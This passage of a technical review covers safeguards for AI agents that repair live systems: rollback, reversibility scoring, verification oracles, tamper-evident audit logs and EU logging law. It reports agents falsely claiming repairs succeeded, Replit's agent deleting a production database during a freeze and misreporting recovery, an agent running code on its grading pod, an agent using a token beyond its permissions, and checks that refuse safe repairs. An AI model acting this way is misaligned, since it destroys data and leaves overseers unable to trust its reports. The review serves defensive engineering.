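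*Atomix* also compared full transactions with returning to a checkpoint and replaying the work. When 10% of operations failed, the two methods were about equally successful. Full transactions completed 73% of a set of web tasks and 63% of a set of desktop tasks, compared with 68% and 62% for checkpoint and replay. The benefit of full transactions appeared in a separate test of irreversible effects, where none escaped in 500 trials.

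Holding changes back works better for files than for running services. An agent can edit a configuration file without affecting the live system, but it can't tell whether the new configuration fixes an overloaded service until real traffic reaches it. Stratus lets the agent try a repair on real traffic, which exposes customers to failed attempts. Cordon protects the live system but doesn't let the agent see whether the repair works there.

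*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, December 2025) describes a simpler rollback system. It lets harmless commands through, blocks those on a list of destructive commands, and copies the working folder before running any other command. It then restores the copy if the command reports an error and discards it if the command reports success.

Rolling back failed commands does not protect against commands that succeed but do the wrong thing. Deleting the billing volume, for example, returns no error, so if the command is missing from the blocked list, the system would accept the deletion and discard the means of recovery. In tests, the system rolled back all 20 failed commands, which is compatible with a true rollback failure rate of up to 14%. Yan acknowledges that restoring files cannot undo a request to an outside service, and proposes compensation for those cases.

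Yan reports that the system adds 14.5% to the time taken, but in the paper's measurements, installing a package took 39% longer with the system (6.51 seconds) than without it (4.69 seconds). Most of the delay came from copying a 250 MB folder, so the percentage would differ for another folder or command.

### Planning the way back before acting

An agent that looks for a way to undo a repair only after it has failed may find that none exists. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore works out the recovery sequence before allowing the action. A person first writes a table of how each action can be reversed. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code searches this table, checks any conditions against the current state, and gives each step a score. In the table below, w is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the person who wrote the entry has in it, and the examples apply the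 scheme to repairs.

| How reversible the action is | Score | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another action reverses it exactly | w | Raise a limit that the worker can lower again |
| Reversible while a condition holds | w, or 0 if the condition fails | Remove two copies of a service while there is room to add them back |
| Another action offsets it at some loss | w × (1 − loss) | Take a payment that the company can refund, minus a fee |
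| It uses something up for good | 0 | Delete the only copy of some data |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 | Send an email |

POLAR gives a recovery sequence the score of its weakest step and refuses the action if that score is below 0.80. If one step scores 0.95 and the other is a refund with w = 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, the refund scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, so POLAR refuses the action. The score is not a probability of recovery. A sequence of ten steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9, but ten independent steps that each had a 90% chance of working would all work only about 35% of the time. Kang, Cho and colleagues call the recovery sequence a hypothesis and "not proof that recovery will succeed".

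Unlike GuardedAct's formula, POLAR would stop the deletion of the billing volume if the table listed deletion as permanent. But it would also refuse to enlarge the disk on any storage system that can't shrink it again, even though that is the safest repair available. Some irreversible actions are harmless, so a low score is a better reason to ask a person than to refuse. POLAR includes a mode that asks, but Kang, Cho and colleagues report comparative results only for the mode that refuses.

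POLAR's results are mixed. The tests used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and service. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest did worse on those tasks, and one of them, gpt-oss-120B, also fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on shop tasks. The scores measure task completion and not the harm that refusals prevented, so they are better evidence of the check's drawbacks than of its benefits.

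Rollback is also rare in research on agents more generally. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. Much of that research concerns an agent's memory, so repair systems could be different. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests a reason why rollback is rare. It lists six ways to interrupt an agent, and rollback requires the most from the surrounding software because every tool that changes something has to supply its own compensating action.

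## Verifying the result of a repair

A rollback starts only if verification, the test run after the action, detects that the repair went wrong. A repair can pass re-validation beforehand and still fail this test. For example, a worker may confirm that a service is still out of memory and restart it, but the service then crashes again as it starts.

An agent's report of success does not verify a repair. On Incident-Arena tasks with several faults, agents carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

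Fu and colleagues also altered one task by having an outside program reintroduce the database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had made a test write to the database that succeeded just before the fault returned, and it took that one success as proof of the repair. The benchmark's own checks rejected all 11 reports.

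### What the usual signals miss

An oracle is the test or signal engineers use to decide whether a repair worked. Stratus, the repair agent with the undo stack, uses three oracles. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe each as weak because it gives only a partial view of the system.

| Oracle | What it detects | Bad repairs that can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alert has cleared | Whether the reported symptom is gone | Deleting needed data to free disk space |
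| Requests succeed | Errors that users would see | A change that makes the service return wrong figures |
| Components are healthy | Programs that have crashed or cannot start | A change that leaves a program running but sends its requests to the wrong address |

An alert can also clear for bad reasons. Emptying a queue clears an alert about its length but deletes customers' messages. Switching off traffic clears an alert about errors because there are no requests left to fail. Fu and colleagues designed their checks to reject shortcuts like these.

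Healthy components are weak evidence that a repair worked when the fault lies in how the components interact. One SREGym problem gives each request only 50 milliseconds to connect and allows 30 retries. A brief shortage of processor time then makes all the requests time out and retry at once. The retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends, even if no program crashes. Clark and colleagues call this a metastable failure.

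The agent must also be unable to change the oracle. An agent that can edit alerts could clear the full-disk alert by raising its threshold from 90% to 98%. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the pod that graded it. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a badly built environment that lacked the criteria for submitting a repair, but production systems can have similar gaps.

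### Combining oracles

In Stratus, a repair is finished only when all three oracles pass. As with other layers, using several oracles helps less the more they miss the same problems.

The deletion of the billing volume passes all three of Stratus's oracles because they check only what is running now. A fourth oracle that measured response times would pass it too. A more useful oracle would list the jobs due to run in the next month and check that the volumes they need still exist.

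*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem in software development. A false acceptance, as the paper uses the term, occurs when a test accepts a program that would, under some real condition, behave in a way that the people responsible for it would reject. Even a perfect test can falsely accept a program if the written requirements are incomplete or the test conditions differ from real ones.

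In one example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. Its version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But the test values were predictable, and the program regenerated them instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the program must store what customers send.

Krentsel and colleagues draw on cases rather than an experiment on repairs, but their argument fits the billing volume well. The missing requirement there is that the month-end job must be able to run.

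Extra oracles also raise more false alarms. If three independent oracles each wrongly reject 5% of good repairs, requiring a repair to pass all three wrongly rejects 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. An oracle that misses the same bad repairs as the existing ones can therefore make verification worse, because it adds only false alarms.

### How long to watch

Verification needs an observation window, a period of monitoring the system before judging the repair, because a good repair may take time to work. In Stratus's example of moving work off a faulty machine, a check halfway through would undo a good repair.

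In 340 Incident-Arena trials, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution and failed only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often, the fault had left damage that somebody still had to clear, such as a backlog or duplicated records. Most of these services did not recover during the three minutes of measurement that followed. Waiting would not have completed those repairs, but a check under continuing traffic showed that they were incomplete.

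Among trials in which the agent carried out the full solution, 72% passed when it then declared the repair complete within two minutes, compared with 19% when it took ten minutes or more. Differences in task difficulty don't explain the gap, since agents that finished quickly also did better within 11 of the 12 tasks that had enough trials to compare. One likely reason is that slower agents kept making changes, as the pass rate was 70% when the agent made no further change and 53% when it did.

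Ordinary code should therefore do the waiting once the agent can no longer change the system. Incident-Arena stops the agent and then measures the service for 180 seconds.

A longer window also helps detect faults that come back. Suppose a program leaks memory and runs out after six hours. A restart clears the alert, and every test passes for the next three minutes. To detect the leak, checks must either continue for more than six hours or measure whether memory use is still climbing. Metastable failures can also return, so Clark and colleagues recommend an oracle that keeps observing long enough to distinguish recovery from relapse.

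Incident-Arena shortens the wait by restarting the affected service or repeating the event that triggered the fault. In 782 failed trials, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive this test. A production team can often restart one copy of a service safely, but deliberately repeating an overload is much riskier.

### How many requests a test needs

The window must also contain enough traffic. Suppose 1% of requests normally fail, and verification has to notice if a repair raises this to 2%. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real rise. The test is one-sided, meaning that it looks only for a rise. The number of requests it needs before the repair, and again afterwards, is approximately:

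n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.01 and 0.02, and z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 90%. This gives n = 2.927² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01², or about 2,530 requests on each side. The expected number of errors is then about 25 before the repair and 51 after it.

| Rise in error rate | Requests on each side | Window at 10 requests a second | Window at 1 request a minute |
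| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 5% | 310 | 31 seconds | 5 hours |
| 1% to 2% | 2,530 | 4 minutes | 42 hours |
| 1% to 1.5% | 8,450 | 14 minutes | 6 days |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 25,650 | 43 minutes | 18 days |

A team with a long record of its normal error rate needs fewer requests after the repair, about 1,180 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The formula assumes that requests fail independently, but real errors often come in bursts, such as when a database stops for ten seconds. A reliable test therefore usually needs more traffic than the table shows.

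The team also has to choose a baseline. During an incident, the error rate is already high just before the repair. Comparing against that rate, as Stratus's commit rule does, shows whether the repair made things worse. To find out whether the repair worked, the team has to compare the service with its healthy state, as Incident-Arena does.

Operators of a quiet service won't wait 42 hours for enough requests to decide whether to keep a repair. A program can send additional test requests, but these cover only the cases that whoever wrote them thought of. A service could answer 2,530 identical test requests correctly and still fail when a customer does something unusual. Operators could instead test only for large rises in the error rate at first, and keep the snapshot until real traffic has provided better evidence.

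### Harm that appears slowly

Checking a repair against more traffic won't reveal damage that never appears as an error. Suppose a repair connects a shop to an out-of-date price list. Every order goes through, so the error rate stays the same while the company charges the wrong prices.

The oracle has to examine the data to detect this. It could compare a sample of prices with the original list, look for duplicate records, or write a record and read it back. Such checks also find damage left by the original fault. In 507 of Incident-Arena's failed trials, duplicated or inconsistent records remained at the end.

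Some damage appears only when a program next uses the data. The team can therefore verify the repair in stages, checking for errors in the first few minutes, the totals at the end of the day, and the billing job when it next runs. They then have to keep the snapshot until the last stage has passed, which takes two weeks in the full-disk example.

### Good repairs undone by mistake

If verification gives a false alarm, the rollback undoes a good repair and brings the original fault back. The share of rollbacks that are mistaken depends on the quality of the repairs as well as on the test. Suppose a test raises a false alarm for 5% of good repairs and detects 90% of bad ones. If 80 out of 100 repairs are good, the system rolls back 4 good repairs and 18 bad ones. If 95 are good, it rolls back about 5 of each, so about half of all rollbacks are mistakes. As agents improve, a test that once worked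 well may need a lower false-alarm rate.

Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If verification runs the same test on 20 separate batches of requests and reverts at the first failure, a harmless repair has a 64% chance of failing at least once. Unrelated disturbances can also cause false alarms. SREGym's noisy runs introduce two kinds of disturbance every five minutes, each lasting two minutes, so a three-minute observation window would almost always overlap with one.

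A team can reduce false alarms by reverting only if the problem persists, though this leaves customers with a bad repair for longer. Waiting makes sense when the error rate has risen slightly, but not when the service has stopped responding.

Another approach is to repair a few copies of the service first and compare them with the unrepaired copies over the same period. A disturbance that affects both groups then won't look like an effect of the repair. The drawback is the smaller sample. If the repaired copies receive 5% of the traffic on a service with 10 requests a second, collecting 2,530 requests from them takes 84 minutes.

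### A controller that watches and reverts

Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, describe a framework that injects faults into a Kubernetes cluster and scores how an agent responds. It includes a controller, a separate program that surrounds each change the agent may make without approval:

1. The controller takes a snapshot of the resource's state.
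2. The agent's change goes ahead.
3. The controller watches the service levels, such as the error rate, for the next few seconds.
4. If they get worse, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why it did so.
5. After two such reverts on the same problem, the third attempt waits for a person.

The controller does not determine why a measurement changed. It handles one resource at a time, which can be a program's deployment settings, configuration or stored passwords. Changes that involve several resources need human approval, which a program simulates in the tests.

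The limit of two reverts is much stricter than Stratus's nine retries, so customers experience fewer failed attempts. It is also a reasonable point to call a person. If false alarms occur 5% of the time and are independent, the chance of two in a row is only 1 in 400, so two reverts suggest a problem with the agent's plan or a lasting disturbance that is affecting the measurements.

Watching for a few seconds is enough to detect that a service has stopped answering, but usually not that a 1% error rate has doubled. Detecting the doubling would take about 25 seconds even at 100 requests a second. The framework tests separately whether the agent has fixed the fault, and it can require a condition to hold continuously for a set time so that a brief improvement doesn't count.

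One of its options counts a condition as passed if the program that supplies the measurements is unreachable. This is convenient in a small test cluster that has no such program, but risky in production, where the repair itself may have broken the monitoring. Incident-Arena instead fails any repair for which evidence is missing.

The experiments by Odmark and colleagues show how misleading small samples can be. For one type of fault, three runs suggested that access to records of past incidents raised the agent's score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate fell to 0.09 with 20 runs and to −0.03 with 40. The experiments compare an agent with and without these records, so they don't measure how much the controller helps.

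### How benchmarks decide that a repair worked

A benchmark's success rate depends on its oracle. The four main benchmarks that test repairs on live systems use different ones.

| Benchmark | A repair passes if |
| --- | --- |
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up afterwards |
| ITBench | The alert clears |
| SREGym | The injected fault is gone and the system is healthy, judged by users' requests and the state of the cluster |
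| Incident-Arena | The service stays within its normal limits for 180 seconds, the repair lasts, protected data is intact and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope |

The descriptions of AIOpsLab and ITBench come from Fu and colleagues, whose own benchmark is the strictest of the four. They also found no observation window in SREGym's description, although Clark and colleagues argue that observation should continue when a failure may return.

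In Incident-Arena, the service recovered in 2,129 of 3,000 trials, but 990 of those repairs failed the other checks. Checking only for recovery would have passed 71% of the trials instead of 38%. On one task, the service recovered in all 150 trials, but 135 of them still failed. These counts are approximate, because the paper gives 1,948 failures in one place and figures that add up to 1,861 in another. Some of the 990 repairs may have been harmless, because a repair failed if it changed any setting outside the permitted list.

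Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent should gain more authority only when an evaluation at that level has shown both recovery and acceptable side effects. A cleared alert is only partial evidence of recovery, and it doesn't show whether the repair had side effects.

Stratus's results on ITBench show that a weak oracle can accept a repair that may not work outside the benchmark. In eight of the 18 repair problems, Stratus succeeded by restarting the failing pods one by one. This worked because ITBench's fault injector targets a particular pod and does not target its replacement, so the fault disappears after a restart. Chen, Pan and colleagues warn that the same strategy may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting or defective hardware.

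The service recovered in the test, but the oracle could not show whether a real fault would have returned. If the fault were a wrong setting, the alert might clear while the new pod started and return once the pod read the setting again. Clark and colleagues point out that a simple loop that restarts pods without diagnosis could solve the same eight problems.

A restart can still be a sensible first step, since it may restore the service while somebody looks for the cause. The system should then record that the service is back but the fault is unresolved, and keep monitoring the service.

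Teams can test an oracle before they rely on it. For every task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A team could also test a blind restart on a fault that it knows will return. If the oracle passes the restart, it can't distinguish a repair from a restart.

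## Audit records

On the last night of the month, the billing job cannot find its volume. Verification accepted the deletion two weeks earlier, so the worker never rolled it back. The audit record did not stop the deletion, but it may now be the quickest way to find a copy, learn why the system allowed the deletion, and check whether other volumes were deleted in the same way.

### What a record contains

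The table shows a record of the deletion. It assumes that the worker first copied the volume to separate storage.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Repair and worker | Repair 308, worker B, fencing token 8 |
| Triggering signal | 16 June, 14:02: disk 96% full |
| State seen | 14:04: volume 417, version 17, attached to no pod, not marked as protected |
| Proposal | Delete volume 417. Agent's stated reason: "unused volume" |
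| Rule applied | Deletion rule, version 12 (allows deletion if unattached and unprotected): allowed |
| Approver | On-call engineer, 14:09, for volume 417 at version 17 only |
| Snapshot | Copy 88, in separate storage, complete at 14:30, kept until 31 July |
| Exact command | 14:31:02: delete volume 417 if it is still at version 17 and nothing is attached |
| Result | 14:31:06: storage system confirms deletion |
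| Verification | 14:36: disk 60% full, alert cleared, change kept |

With this record, the engineer can restore copy 88 before the company sends any invoices and avoid the delay PocketOS had during its long search for a copy.

The record also helps show what went wrong. The agent, the rule and the approver all relied on the same fact, that no pod was using the volume, so replacing the model or blaming the approver would not fix the fault. Once the engineer knows this, she can search the log for every other deletion that version 12 of the rule allowed and restore those volumes before anyone needs them.

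The record of what the agent saw needs a time and a version number, or a reviewer can't tell whether the agent misread the facts or the facts changed later. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes how an out-of-date record that an agent uses at step 3 may not cause a failure until step 18. It also points out that nobody has settled how much of an agent's work to record, since a single model call is too small a unit and recording the whole sequence takes a lot of resources. Repairs make this easier, because only a few of an agent's commands change anything. A system can record every change in full and keep only the readings that the proposal relied on.

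### Intent before the act, outcome after it

The table above combines at least two entries. The worker writes the intent, which is everything down to the exact command, before sending the command, and writes the outcome afterwards.

A worker that logs a deletion only afterwards could crash between deleting the volume and writing the entry, leaving a missing volume and no record of why. An entry written only beforehand would not show whether the deletion worked, failed or never happened. Vanlightly recommends the database technique of journaling, in which a system logs each operation before applying it, so that someone can undo the operation or at least investigate it.

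After a crash, the two entries tell a recovering system different things:

| In the log | What the recovering system can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| No intent | The worker did not send the command. |
| Intent without outcome | The command may have succeeded, failed, never left the worker, or still be on its way. |
| Intent and outcome | The target reported the recorded result. |

The conclusion in the first row holds only if the worker waits for confirmation that the intent entry is on disk before it acts. If the entry is still in memory when the machine loses power, it is lost, but the deletion remains in effect.

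A recovering system looks for intents without recorded outcomes to find work that may be unfinished. If volume 417 is gone, the deletion has probably happened. If it still exists, the system can send the same command again, because the command's condition prevents the deletion if the billing job has attached the volume in the meantime. An instruction to add 100 GB is safe to repeat only with its original idempotency key, so the intent must include that key.

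The recovering system should then add its own outcome entry, such as "15:10: volume not found; original reply missing". Editing the intent entry to make the repair look complete would hide that nobody saw the deletion succeed.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The execution layer, the ordinary code that carries out the agent's requests, should write these entries because it has the exact command and the target's reply, whereas the agent has only what is in its context. Steinder and Franke note that operating systems have always treated a program's report of its own status as truthful, but that agents can falsely report success or delete evidence of failure. They call for audit logs that the agent cannot modify.

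An agent can also give a false account because it has misunderstood something. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved each file to a folder that did not exist, which destroyed the files. It then found the old folder empty and took this as confirmation. A log written by the execution layer would have contained the first command's error. (The user has since deleted the post on which this account rests.)

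The best-known case is the Replit deletion of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

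Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, as it had said. But the agent was wrong about recovery. The technology news site The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

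A record with the number of the latest checkpoint would have been more reliable for Lemkin than the agent's answer. The Register reports that he also complained that the agent had hidden bugs with invented data and false reports. A log of the tests that ran, with their results, would have contradicted such reports and might have exposed these earlier problems. Outsiders cannot fully reconstruct the events because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence.

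The agent's account still belongs in the record, provided it is labelled as the agent's. The agent's description of volume 417 as an "unused volume" is poor evidence that the volume was unused, but it helps establish what the agent told the approver.

The execution layer also records only the commands that pass through it. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, so a repair system's log might not have included the deletion. The target's own log would still have an entry. A team that regularly compares the two logs can detect when someone or something has bypassed the checks, because the change will appear only in the target's log.

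### Detecting changes to the log

An agent that has to free disk space may well delete old audit logs without intending to hide anything. Someone who wants to hide a mistake may also edit the log. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable but does not prevent them.

The usual building block is a hash, a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. With a good hash function, any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

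A toy hash chain starts from 100. To get each new hash, the system multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Deleted volume 417 | 7 × 100 + 417 = 1,117 | 117 |
| 2. Disk 60% full | 7 × 117 + 60 = 879 | 879 |
| 3. Deleted copy 88 | 7 × 879 + 88 = 6,241 | 241 |

Suppose someone changes 417 to 471 in the first entry. Its hash should now be 171, but the log contains 117. If they correct that hash, the second no longer matches, and so on to the end. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain, because the hash after entry 1 would then have to be 7 × 117 + 88 = 907, and the log contains 241. (A forger could easily defeat this toy function by choosing convenient numbers. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 256 bits long.)

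But if someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still have correct hashes, and an engineer would conclude that copy 88 still exists. Someone who can write to the whole log could also change entry 1 and recompute every hash, making the last one 887. The team can detect either change only if it keeps the latest hash, 241, somewhere the forger can't reach, such as an account with another provider. Entries added since the team last saved a hash can still be changed or deleted without detection.

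Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), assume that the log server may be dishonest and rely on outside auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Programs that add entries immediately pass each new hash to the auditors. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Their scheme also does not detect entries that were false when added, or restore a destroyed log, which would require a second copy.

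Checking an entry in a hash chain is slow when the log is large, because the auditor has to work through every entry from that one to the latest hash. A Merkle tree needs far fewer steps. The server hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. With eight entries, an auditor who holds the root can check entry 3 using only three other hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with each of these in turn and compares the result with the root.

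Doubling the log adds one hash to the check, so the check takes about 27 hashes for a log of 80 million entries. At that size, Crosby and Wallach's prototype used 3 KB of data to prove that an entry was present, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

Their main contribution was an efficient way to prove that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had three entries and receives a new root when it has seven. The server sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for 3 and 4, one for 5 and 6 together, and one for 7. The auditor computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If the results match the saved root and the received one, nobody has changed the first three entries. An extension of the method lets the server delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted no others.

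The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, so a repair system that writes 10,000 entries a day would need about six seconds of processing a day. A plain hash chain would probably be enough for a log this small, and the team would do better to work on saving the latest hash elsewhere and having someone check the log against it.

### When the log is unavailable

If the log stops accepting entries during an incident, the system can either halt its repairs or carry on without a record.

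The argument for halting is that unrecorded repairs are hard to recover from. If a worker crashes halfway through one, its replacement finds no record of the unfinished repair and may start it again from the beginning. If the repair causes gradual damage, engineers may never find the cause. An intruder, or an agent with excessive permissions, could also switch off the log to act unseen. Halting is also consistent with the nuclear industry's rule that having several defences does not justify running without one of them.

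The argument for carrying on when the audit log is down is that halting can prolong an outage. Suppose the log is down 0.1% of the time. If its failures are unrelated to incidents, halting blocks about one repair in 1,000. But a full disk or a broken network can take down the log and the service together. If the log fails in one incident out of ten, halting blocks a tenth of all repairs, probably in the worst incidents. An engineer would then make the changes by hand, quite possibly with no better record.

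A team can avoid most of this conflict by reserving space for entries on another disk and copying them to the main log later. At 2 KB each, 5,000 entries take up only 10 MB. If both places fail, whether to proceed should depend on the action. Restarting a web server can go ahead because it leaves little to trace, but deleting a volume should wait for a person. If the log fails only after the worker has made a good repair, the worker should leave the repair in place and keep trying to write the outcome entry.

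How much a team loses by acting without a record is uncertain. Crosby and Wallach measured speed and proof size, not harm. Results did not clearly improve with UndoBench's journal or with the incident records that Odmark and colleagues gave their agent, but neither study set out to measure whether audit records reduce harm. The case for audit records therefore rests on reasoning and on incidents such as Replit's. A team could test the records' value by staging a deletion, giving some engineers the full record and others only the agent's summary, and timing how long each group takes to restore the data.

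### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 of the Act states that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

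Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider, which develops the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk. A company that builds a repair agent for its own services could be both provider and deployer.

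These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing a repair agent's model might count as such a change. For AI in Annex I products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where the product's own safety law gives equal protection.

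Most repair agents will probably fall outside these rules. Any that are covered will most likely fall under Annex III's category of safety components in critical infrastructure, which covers critical digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. The 2026 amendment excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as automation or efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that repairs an online shop should therefore be exempt. One that repairs an electricity grid's control software could be covered, because a wrong repair might cut off power to people who depend on it. An agent at a cloud provider whose customers include hospitals is harder to classify.

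Even where the three articles apply, they do not require tamper evidence or separate entries for intent and outcome. Six months of logs would be enough to trace the billing volume, but not a volume a company uses once a year to prepare its accounts.

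## Evidence on safeguards used together

Most experiments on repair safeguards test a single mechanism, such as a key or a rollback. A team that installs several also needs to know how well they work together. There is much less evidence on that, and it comes in four kinds.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation: switching off one layer at a time | How much worse the system does without that layer | Whether the layers miss the same bad actions |
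| Studies of failed runs | Where errors began and which warnings agents ignored | How often the safeguards worked |
| Incident reports | That a particular combination of failures can happen | How likely it is |
| Vendors' claims | That a product exists and customers use it | Whether customers do better with it than without it |

### Removing one layer at a time

*AOI* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system in which one agent plans, one only reads and one makes changes. A safety verifier checks the agents' commands before they run. The system also takes a snapshot (a "checkpoint" in the paper) before each repair and restores it after a serious failure. The team injected faults into a simulated cloud service and compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part, averaging each figure over five runs.

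| Version | Incidents resolved | Mean time to resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 94.2% | 22.1 min |
| No safety verifier | 92.0% | 24.3 min |
| No snapshots | 91.1% | 25.8 min |
| No compression of logs and measurements | 88.5% | 29.8 min |
| One agent instead of three | 84.6% | 31.4 min |

Unresolved incidents rose from 5.8% to 8.0% without the verifier and to 8.9% without snapshots. Both differences are larger than the variation between runs. Removing a check also made recovery slower, presumably because failed repairs took longer to fix.

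These figures are weak evidence about safety because they measure only whether and how fast the system resolved the incident. A verifier that prevents one disaster per thousand repairs would hardly change the success rate. Bai and colleagues did measure false-positive actions and a safety score when they compared their system with others, but they left both out of the ablation. The tests also used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

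Removing snapshots had a small effect in AOI, whereas removing undo in the Stratus ablation cut success by two-thirds on a handful of problems from the same test framework. The scenarios and models differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. One possible reason for the gap is that AOI's verifier stops many bad repairs before they need undoing. If so, snapshots would matter much more without the verifier. The losses from removing each part separately add up to 5.3 percentage points, but the loss from removing both could be much larger, and the AOI ablation didn't test that.

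*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) tests a system of typed actions with and without its outer safety layers as a group, and leaves the removal of single layers to future work. The planned tests would switch off permission filtering, validation and confirmation one at a time, each only in the scenarios relevant to it. A fourth layer, which limits the data that an action can reach, is a good safeguard but hard to test because it is built into the storage system and cannot be switched off.

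### Why ablation cannot establish independence

Suppose a team tries the same 1,000 bad actions on three systems, each with three layers. The table shows how many actions get through.

| Layers switched on | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Any one | 100 | 30 | 300 |

An ablation covers only the first two rows, in which the systems look identical. The layers are independent only in A, where each misses 10% of actions and any two together miss 1%. In B, each layer misses 3%, so two independent layers would both miss about one action in 1,000. The actual figure is ten, because an action that gets past one layer is more likely to get past another. In C, each layer misses 30%, but two layers both miss only ten actions in 1,000, rather than the 90 expected if they were independent, because each tends to catch what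 another lets through.

An ablation can sometimes disprove independence. If three layers are independent, the square of the share that gets past all three must equal the product of the shares that get past each pair. Here 0.001² = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, so A passes this test, but B and C pass it too.

The difference matters when one event disables two layers. If an intruder uses a stolen credential to switch off two of the three, B lets through 30 of the 1,000 actions and C lets through 300. A team that had run only an ablation could not tell which system it had.

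To find out, the team has to test with different combinations of layers switched off. Three layers have eight combinations, counting all on and all off, and five layers have 32. For checks that only read a proposal, the team can instead run every check on every bad action, even after one has rejected it, and record every result. A single pass over the 1,000 actions is then enough to count how many each combination would miss.

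This shortcut doesn't work for snapshots and rollback, which have to act on a real system. It also misses changes in the agent's behaviour, since an agent may react to one check's refusal by proposing something that another check lets through. To cover both cases, the team needs a test cluster where it can switch the layers off.

A test should also disrupt the resources that layers share. Filling the disk, cutting the network or supplying an out-of-date list of volumes may disable several layers at once, including some that nobody expected to be affected. Switching layers off by name tests only the dependencies the team already knows about.

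### What 95 failed runs contained

Records of failed runs can show what a safeguard would have had to detect. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failures from six multi-agent systems. They traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it, then looked for evidence against that error and for any attempt to correct it.

Errors usually began early. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error came 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as an agent claiming to have checked something it had never looked at.

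In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs and failed to act on it in 60 (88%). In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

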